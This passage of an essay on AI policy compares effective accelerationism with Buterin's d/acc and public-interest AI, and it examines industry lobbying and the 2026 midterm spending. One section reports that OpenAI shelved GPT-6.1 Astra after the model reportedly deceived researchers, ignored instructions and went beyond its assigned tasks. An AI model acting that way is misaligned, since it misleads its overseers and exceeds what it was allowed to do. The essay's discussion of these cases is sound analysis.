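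The alternatives O'Neill and colleagues propose are less convincing. They want to govern AI as a commons, following Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed shared resources such as fisheries without a private owner or a central state. This is closer to Verdon's competing network states than either side might like, although Ostrom's communities limited what their members could take. They also suggest nationalising AI development or giving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, but Verdon's warnings about corruption and ignorance at the top apply fully to both proposals.

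They also propose turning the main AI laboratories into non-profit organisations. OpenAI already had a non-profit board when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The organisation's charitable purpose did not stop employees from siding with him, and the board reversed its decision only after they threatened to leave. Buterin (2023) wrote in *My techno-optimism* that the arrangement seemed "an abject failure", because five people had made a crucial decision on secret information and would not explain it.

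O'Neill and colleagues' most interesting suggestion is that artificial general intelligence might make planning work. Verdon thinks planners must fail partly because they have to use models a human being can understand. A very capable AI would not have this limitation, so people who expect such machines soon should be less confident than Hayek was that planning is impossible. Hayek could still reply that some of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist until people have to choose. Few of us know how much we want a larger flat until we see what we would have to give up for it. Citizens could also hardly check a plan too complex for any person to understand, which is a problem for O'Neill and colleagues' proposal that citizens vote on the options.

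E/acc's supporters also reply, more practically, that safety rules entrench the large companies they are supposed to restrain. Andreessen made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks some AI executives who ask for regulation are like the bootleggers, because they would profit from rules that kept out competitors.

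The arithmetic supports his argument when a rule costs every company the same amount. A $5 million safety audit would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, also provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and the market became more concentrated.

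Legislators can exempt small companies, but the thresholds for exemption can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, thought that these thresholds answered the complaint that the bill threatened open-source developers, but he criticised the bill for being too closely tailored to the conditions of its time. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. This illustrates Verdon's claim that regulators work with crude models of a changing system. It supports basing rules on harm instead of training budgets, but it is only weak support for having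 no rules.

### Choosing what to speed up

Buterin's view, d/acc, is the most developed attempt to keep e/acc's enthusiasm but drop its trust in the market to choose technology's direction. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He accepts much of the case for speed. He thinks that even a decade's delay in technology would be extremely harmful, and that American drug regulators are far too slow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, which comes from the effective altruist circles that e/acc mocks, the host Rob Wiblin said he particularly liked Buterin's 2023 essay.

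Buterin agrees with Andreessen that newer technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but denies that a "techno-capital machine" does this by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate had led governments and companies to pay for research. Defenders of markets can fairly add that competition among manufacturers also pushed the price down, but other people had helped direct that competition toward solar power.

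Vitalik Buterin wants people to choose technologies that make defence easier than attack. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with a weak central government and frequent referendums. Better air filters and faster vaccines could similarly help a society withstand pandemics with fewer lockdowns and mandates. In computing, he favours secure hardware and cryptography. He also likes Community Notes, the Twitter system that adds corrections to posts when users who normally disagree find them helpful. His approach draws on "differential technology development", an idea from effective altruism.

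Buterin thinks that e/acc without the defensive part would be unstable even if nobody monopolised AI, because where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and stays in power permanently. This directly challenges Verdon, who wants to spread AI as widely as possible and expects defenders to use it as well as attackers. Verdon may be right about some kinds of attack. AI could help a company find and repair a flaw in its software overnight, but vaccinating a billion people would take much longer.

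Buterin also doubts that competition would keep many AI systems in balance. He cites Ethereum, the blockchain network he co-founded, whose community tries to prevent any one program or group from dominating. The share of users running the network's most popular program fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only after people campaigned for the change. He points out that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. He expects the problem to be worse with AI, because a system that can improve itself might pull ahead before anyone else could respond.

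D/acc requires somebody to decide what counts as defensive, which is difficult because some technologies help both sides. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers. Buterin admits that the classification will be imperfect and compares it with "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about exactly what it covers. AI safety researchers raised a harder objection with him. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the good technologies first, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous ones.

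Buterin's first answer is legal liability. If the polluting firm in the example had to pay $2 for every dollar of its sales, it would have to clean up or close, and no official would need to predict how. This fits Hayek's argument because it puts the missing cost back into the price. Buterin would consider imposing liability on users, AI companies and even the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them all a reason to take care. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

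If liability were not enough, he would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from each of three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company, and home computers would be exempt. This is much less intrusive than the global police force Verdon fears. But any one of the bodies could shut down most of the industry by refusing to sign, and Verdon would reasonably ask who controls them.

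The two men debated their positions in 2026 in the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Much of the discussion was about open source and whether AI development should slow down. Both dislike concentrated power, but Buterin is more willing to use some of it in an emergency.

### Competition and safety at the AI companies

Whether competition makes AI safer depends partly on what companies do when a model fails its safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.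 OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

An e/acc supporter can cite this as an example of the market working. OpenAI was competing hard and had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It still gave up a product that Gangwar says was expected to be a major improvement. Few customers would pay for an assistant that lies to them, so the company had a commercial reason to be careful. Its researchers also knew things about the model that no outside planner could have known.

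Critics can reply that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and that these particular faults would have annoyed paying customers. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that pleased its customers and endangered everyone else, particularly if a rival was about to release something similar. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether a company would do that, and when a company releases a model despite doubts, the decision may never be reported. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November and may have fixed the problems by then, but outsiders have to rely heavily on its word.

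The companies' heads don't seem to think that competition sets the right pace either. According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Each company may fear losing its place if it slows down alone. Or the companies may be acting as Andreessen's bootleggers, since those in front have the most to gain from a rule that holds everyone where they are. We can't tell which explanation is right from their statements alone. A proposal that restricted the leaders more than their smaller rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

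Suppose the staff of an AI company decide that their strongest model is too unsafe to sell, so the company cancels the release but keeps using the model for its own research. Verdon's supporters could call this an example of the use of dispersed knowledge, because the people closest to the model noticed the danger and their employer listened. Critics could say that competition had pushed the company to build a system that its own staff didn't trust.

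Keeping the model internal would not make it safe, and would also remove it from the market. Customers couldn't refuse to buy it, and competitors couldn't easily expose its faults. A few managers at the top of a hierarchy would decide how to use a system more powerful than anything the company sells, and Verdon thinks nobody in that position knows enough to plan for everyone else.

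## Whose interests has e/acc served?

Guillaume Verdon runs a company that designs AI chips, and Marc Andreessen's firm owns shares in many AI companies. Both men would probably be richer if people followed their advice. Molly White and Ali Breland count this heavily against effective accelerationism, and it is a reason to look at what its supporters have done with their money and influence.

### What an interest argument can show

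An interest argument explains why people hold a belief by pointing out that they benefit from it. This explanation can be correct even if the belief is true. For example, a dairy farmer who says that milk contains calcium is right, even if he says it to sell milk.

A person's interests do affect how much weight their opinion deserves. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a proposed AI rule would do more harm than good. An economist with no stake in the matter would call the rule harmful 80% of the time if it was harmful and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If the economist calls it harmful, your estimate should rise to 80%. An investor who would lose money from the rule might call it harmful 95% of the time if it was harmful and 85% of the time if it wasn't. The investor's opposition should raise your estimate only to about 53%. It shouldn't lower your estimate, because the investor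 is still slightly more likely to oppose a harmful rule than a beneficial one.

We learn the most from what people say when it goes against their own interests. If the same investor supports the rule, your estimate that the rule is harmful should fall from 50% to 25%, because the investor would be three times as likely to support a harmless rule as a harmful one.

These numbers apply only to testimony. If the investor shows that a safety audit would cost a startup half its revenue, anyone can check the arithmetic, and the investor's motives no longer matter. But people with a stake in the outcome also choose which arguments to present. Each argument can be sound while the selection is misleading, so a listener has to look for what they left out.

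Self-interest can also spread a belief without anybody lying. Suppose a hundred people write sincerely about AI online, and ten of them want it to develop as fast as possible. If investors promote and hire only those ten, readers will soon see their view far more often than the others. Something like this probably happened to e/acc in 2023, when Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the label, which few people had heard of.

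Some critics conclude more from this argument than it supports. Maréchal (2026) points out in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry is about to create artificial general intelligence. The AI Now Institute likewise calls such claims central to how AI companies attract investment. This is good evidence that the belief is profitable. But Maréchal also calls the wider set of beliefs about superintelligence and our posthuman successors "bonkers", and the profitability of a belief doesn't show that. Whether machines will soon match human experts depends on what they can do, and they have been improving very quickly.

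The same test applies to people who want more caution, though it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers. Researchers who study catastrophic risks would lose funding if nobody worried about those risks. Fortune (2026) judged that a patchwork of state rules would favour the AI company Anthropic and its political allies, while a slow Congress would favour their opponents. Technology critics have interests too, though usually much smaller ones. White's newsletter depends on readers who like what it publishes, and some presumably subscribe because they already distrust the industry.

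### Verdon's chips and Andreessen's portfolio

Verdon's company, Extropic, announced $14.1 million of funding in December 2023. At the end of July 2026, it announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce worth $75 million (Extropic, 2026). The money would come from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Joe Biden signed in 2022 to subsidise American chipmaking. 钛媒体 (TMTPost), a Chinese technology news site, reported that $75 million was a maximum and that the department would fix the final sum after completing its checks.

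Nazzaro (2026) reported in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that the department required a minority stake in return from all seven companies in the programme.

Extropic has an interest in more people using AI. Its *Z1T* (2026) describes demand for today's dominant type of AI model as "seemingly insatiable" and says the company's Z1 chip could run similar models with over 100 times the energy efficiency of ordinary AI processors. But Verdon's philosophy fits his product less well than critics might expect, because he wants civilisation to have vastly more electricity, and a chip that saves electricity is most valuable when electricity is scarce.

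Andreessen Horowitz has much more at stake. It has bought shares in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, among many others, and in January 2026 it announced that it had raised about $15 billion to invest. Andreessen also joined the board of Facebook (now Meta) in 2008, and the company later became a leading publisher of free AI models.

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", which argued that government was helping large companies and crushing startups. Their firm's later proposals for a federal AI law would punish people who misuse AI, require some transparency from developers and stop the states from regulating how companies build models. A startup investor could want all of this without being influenced by Verdon or Nick Land.

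### From SB 1047 to the White House

The biggest AI policy fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety tests for the most expensive models. Andreessen Horowitz and Tan's Y Combinator led the startups' campaign against it. Some opponents said it could send developers to prison, which was a serious exaggeration. The early text exposed developers to prosecution for perjury only if they lied to the state about safety, and legislators later removed that provision.

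OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill as well. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, which was not clearly against his interest, because the bill would have restricted his rival OpenAI as well as his own AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump that July, and each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting him. On a podcast explaining their decision, they complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI. Andreessen said the final straw was Biden's proposal to tax very rich people's gains on investments they had not yet sold. The tax would have hit venture capitalists hard, because much of their wealth is in startup shares that are hard to sell. Andreessen could argue that it would also have reduced investment in new technology,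 so the endorsement fits his principles, but it fits his financial interests at least as well. Horowitz later said he would also give money to support Kamala Harris, citing a long friendship.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that month, the administration's AI Action Plan called for faster permits for data centres, encouraged open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

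Up to this point, an e/acc supporter could be pleased with nearly everything except what happened in the Senate. But on 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord is hardly the policy Andreessen's 2023 manifesto called for, since the manifesto listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" as enemies.

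### The 2026 midterms

Andreessen and Horowitz then tried to elect a friendlier Congress. They each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one national AI law that overrides state laws. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the super PAC's side as trying to punish legislators who pushed state rules.

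The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, sound rather like e/acc supporters complaining about "decels". Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes them warning of "a vast force" that wants to slow AI down. It also quotes Brendan Fischer, of the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, who accused a few megadonors of pressing both parties to adopt the industry's agenda "regardless of what voters actually want".

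Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. The network's most expensive fight was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It spent over $8.1 million to keep him from winning the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

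After that, Leading the Future became cautious. It still had $31.5 million in hand at mid-year (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), but Stan reports that it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that AI super PACs had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

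Backing likely winners made Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, look powerful, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman advertised a success rate of roughly 92%.

Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was the $4.8 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists two other competitive races that the network lost, in Montana and North Carolina. The day after the vote, Hashim wrote in Transformer that industry groups had failed while safety groups "won big" (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's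 money less, and thinks a strong AI law is now much more likely.

Hashim's account is a little too kind to the safety groups. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so almost anyone who backed Republicans did badly. Gage notes that Public First's Democrats won but its Republicans mostly lost. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is now going to Congress.

By Gage's figures, Leading the Future's network spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by safety groups and populist opponents of the industry. Anthropic had given $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, though Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. If Andreessen's investments are a reason to distrust his politics, Anthropic's donations deserve some of the same suspicion, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose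 president was funding the other side.

The midterms also tested the idea that money spreads beliefs, and money did not spread this belief very far. In a March NBC News poll cited by Fortune, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in November local voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### What would have happened anyway

Most of this political activity did not depend on e/acc. Large companies usually oppose rules that would cost them money, so Google had reason to oppose SB 1047 without e/acc's theory of entropy. Sledge reports that the new AI super PACs copied their methods from Fairshake, which represents the crypto industry, and that industry has its own reasons for disliking regulators. As president of OpenAI, Brockman had an obvious motive for giving to Leading the Future, whatever he thinks of Verdon.

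Leading the Future behaves like an ordinary lobby. In May 2026 it endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, three Democrats who had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A group that wants access to whoever wins would have more reason to support them than a group devoted to acceleration. Another political group, Innovation Council Action, has the kind of connection that is common in Washington. Its directors include executives at the venture firm of David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

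E/acc probably contributed a vocabulary and some enthusiasm. Opposing "decels" on behalf of civilisation sounds braver and less selfish than opposing safety rules because they are expensive, so engineers may be more willing to do it in public. Verdon's fame must also have helped Extropic, since few young chip companies have a founder with such a large following. These effects are real but hard to measure. If e/acc had never existed, Andreessen would very likely still have fought SB 1047, backed Trump and paid for Leading the Future.

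### Where principle and profit point apart

When a policy both matches a supporter's beliefs and benefits their investments, no one can tell from their choice which of the two mattered. Cases where beliefs and investments at least partly conflict are more useful for judging motive.

| Question | What the ideology predicts | What investors' interest predicts | What prominent figures did |
|---|---|---|---|
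| Open-weight models | Support, because they spread power | Support from investors in startups; less from owners of closed labs | Andreessen Horowitz defended them and invested in closed labs as well |
| Antitrust | Verdon's dislike of concentration favours it; Andreessen's trust in markets does not | Restrain the giants, but let them buy startups | Tan's Y Combinator backed remedies against Google; Andreessen complained about blocked acquisitions |
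| Chip export controls | Oppose them, to spread computing power; Andreessen's patriotism points the other way | Mixed | No common position |
| Public computing resources | Distrust state provision, but welcome wider access | Support, because startups would get cheap computing | Andreessen Horowitz asked for them |
| Licences for AI companies | Oppose | Startups lose; OpenAI's shareholders might gain | Andreessen opposed them |
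| One national AI law | Let states compete and experiment | Support, because it lowers costs | Andreessen paid to campaign for it |
| Government stakes in companies | Refuse | Accept, if the terms are good | Verdon's company signed a letter of intent |

Open-weight models are the defenders' best example, but supporting them is not a very hard test of whose interests e/acc serves, because they also benefit most of Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. Startups can build products on a free model without paying OpenAI. The firm has defended a company's right to publish its models, but a movement that mainly wanted to spread power might ask for more than that. Andreessen Horowitz has not made publication a condition of its funding, and Safe Superintelligence, one of its investments, has published nothing.

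Tan and Andreessen have emphasised different things on antitrust. In 2025 Y Combinator told a federal court that Google was a monopolist that had stunted the startup ecosystem, and supported strong remedies. In "The Little Tech Agenda", Andreessen and Horowitz objected that regulators were stopping big companies from buying startups. Both positions suit investors, who want their companies to have room to grow and then wealthy buyers. But allowing big companies to buy possible rivals concentrates power, which Andreessen says he opposes.

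Export controls are little help in judging whose interests e/acc has served. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, which is an argument for restricting China's access to advanced chips. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a powerful open model in January 2025, he called it "a profound gift to the world". It is also unclear whether the controls help his investments, since companies that compete with Chinese models gain from them, while those that build on free Chinese models may lose.

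Andreessen Horowitz has also asked the federal government to give startups and researchers access to computing power and data. Verdon could defend this as a way to spread AI, but it is an odd request from people who think markets allocate resources better than governments do. The firm opposed SB 1047, which would also have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though it had other reasons to oppose the bill.

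Licensing is the clearest case of Andreessen opposing something a large AI company wanted. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the government should license developers of the most powerful models. Andreessen attacked such ideas the next month, even though his firm owned shares in OpenAI and might have profited from licensing. He deserves only a little credit for this, because the firm also invests in many startups that licensing could have hurt.

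The campaign for a single national law counts against him more heavily. Verdon wants governments to compete under different rules until the best ones emerge, and fifty states with fifty AI laws come closer to that than one federal law. A defender could reply that companies can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state ends up regulating the whole country, which isn't experimentation either. This objection is reasonable, but it would also justify a strong national law, and Leading the Future wants a light one.

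Extropic's letter of intent is the strangest case because Verdon thinks officials know too little to direct technology, yet his company may take public money from officials who picked seven firms to support, and give the government shares in return. He could fairly say that refusing would only leave the money to others, but almost anyone who takes a subsidy could defend it the same way.

None of these cases shows a prominent supporter giving up a large profit for the philosophy. The supporters may still be sincere. Verdon gave up a well-paid job to work on his ideas, although founders who take such risks also hope to become rich.

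### The reply from concentrated power

Defenders of e/acc say its critics are wrong about who holds power. In their view, a few large AI laboratories are working with governments to control the most important technology in history, and e/acc is fighting them. Verdon warned in 2026 about the gap between whoever has the best AI and everyone else, and he wants people to own their AI systems. In late 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden's officials had advised him not to fund AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three large companies to lead the field. He said the meetings helped persuade him to support Trump. The evidence for what officials told him is mainly his own account, but his anger seems genuine.

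This reply works much better for Verdon than for Andreessen. Extropic is a small company trying to compete with Nvidia, and Verdon has consistently wanted AI to be widely owned. Andreessen's firm owns shares in some of the large laboratories, and he and OpenAI's president both funded Leading the Future. If the candidates it backed had won, the new Congress would have been friendlier to OpenAI as well as to its smallest rivals.

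Making AI models widely available doesn't give people the computing power to run them. Anyone with a laptop can download a leading open model, but may still need thousands of dollars' worth of rented chips to use it well. The companies that own the data centres keep that advantage even if every laboratory publishes its work.

### Public-interest AI

In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (*Science*, 2025), Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who studies AI governance, describes effective accelerationism as the leading form of a belief that AI should advance without restraint to transform society. Okolo writes that its supporters often dismiss existential risk because they think stagnation is the greater danger. As an alternative, Okolo proposes public-interest AI, which "inverts" this outlook. Okolo wants progress to be fairer, more sustainable and democratically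 accountable, and wants developers to align AI "with public values rather than solely with private interests".

The word "solely" leaves room in Okolo's alternative for companies to make money and for technology to advance. An accelerationist first asks how fast a model can improve and trusts that people will find uses for it. Someone developing AI in the public interest would start with a need, such as diagnosing tuberculosis in clinics without a specialist, and then ask what kind of system would help. A company may never build that system if the clinics can't pay for it.

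Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, shows what this could look like. Its makers trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, the training methods and details of the data. Verdon ought to like it, since anyone can download it and no company controls it, but he might dislike the government funding. Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models, and a public project would need far more money to match them.

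Verdon's best objection is that officials have interests too. Politicians want to be re-elected, agencies want bigger budgets, and researchers who call for public AI may hope to receive the grants. As with Andreessen, these interests are a reason to trust them less, but don't show that they are wrong. Okolo would have to reply by appealing to accountability. Voters can remove a government that spends money on useless AI, though they would need to know enough about the spending to notice. Andreessen Horowitz answers to its investors, and someone who loses a job to one of its companies has no vote in how the firm is run.
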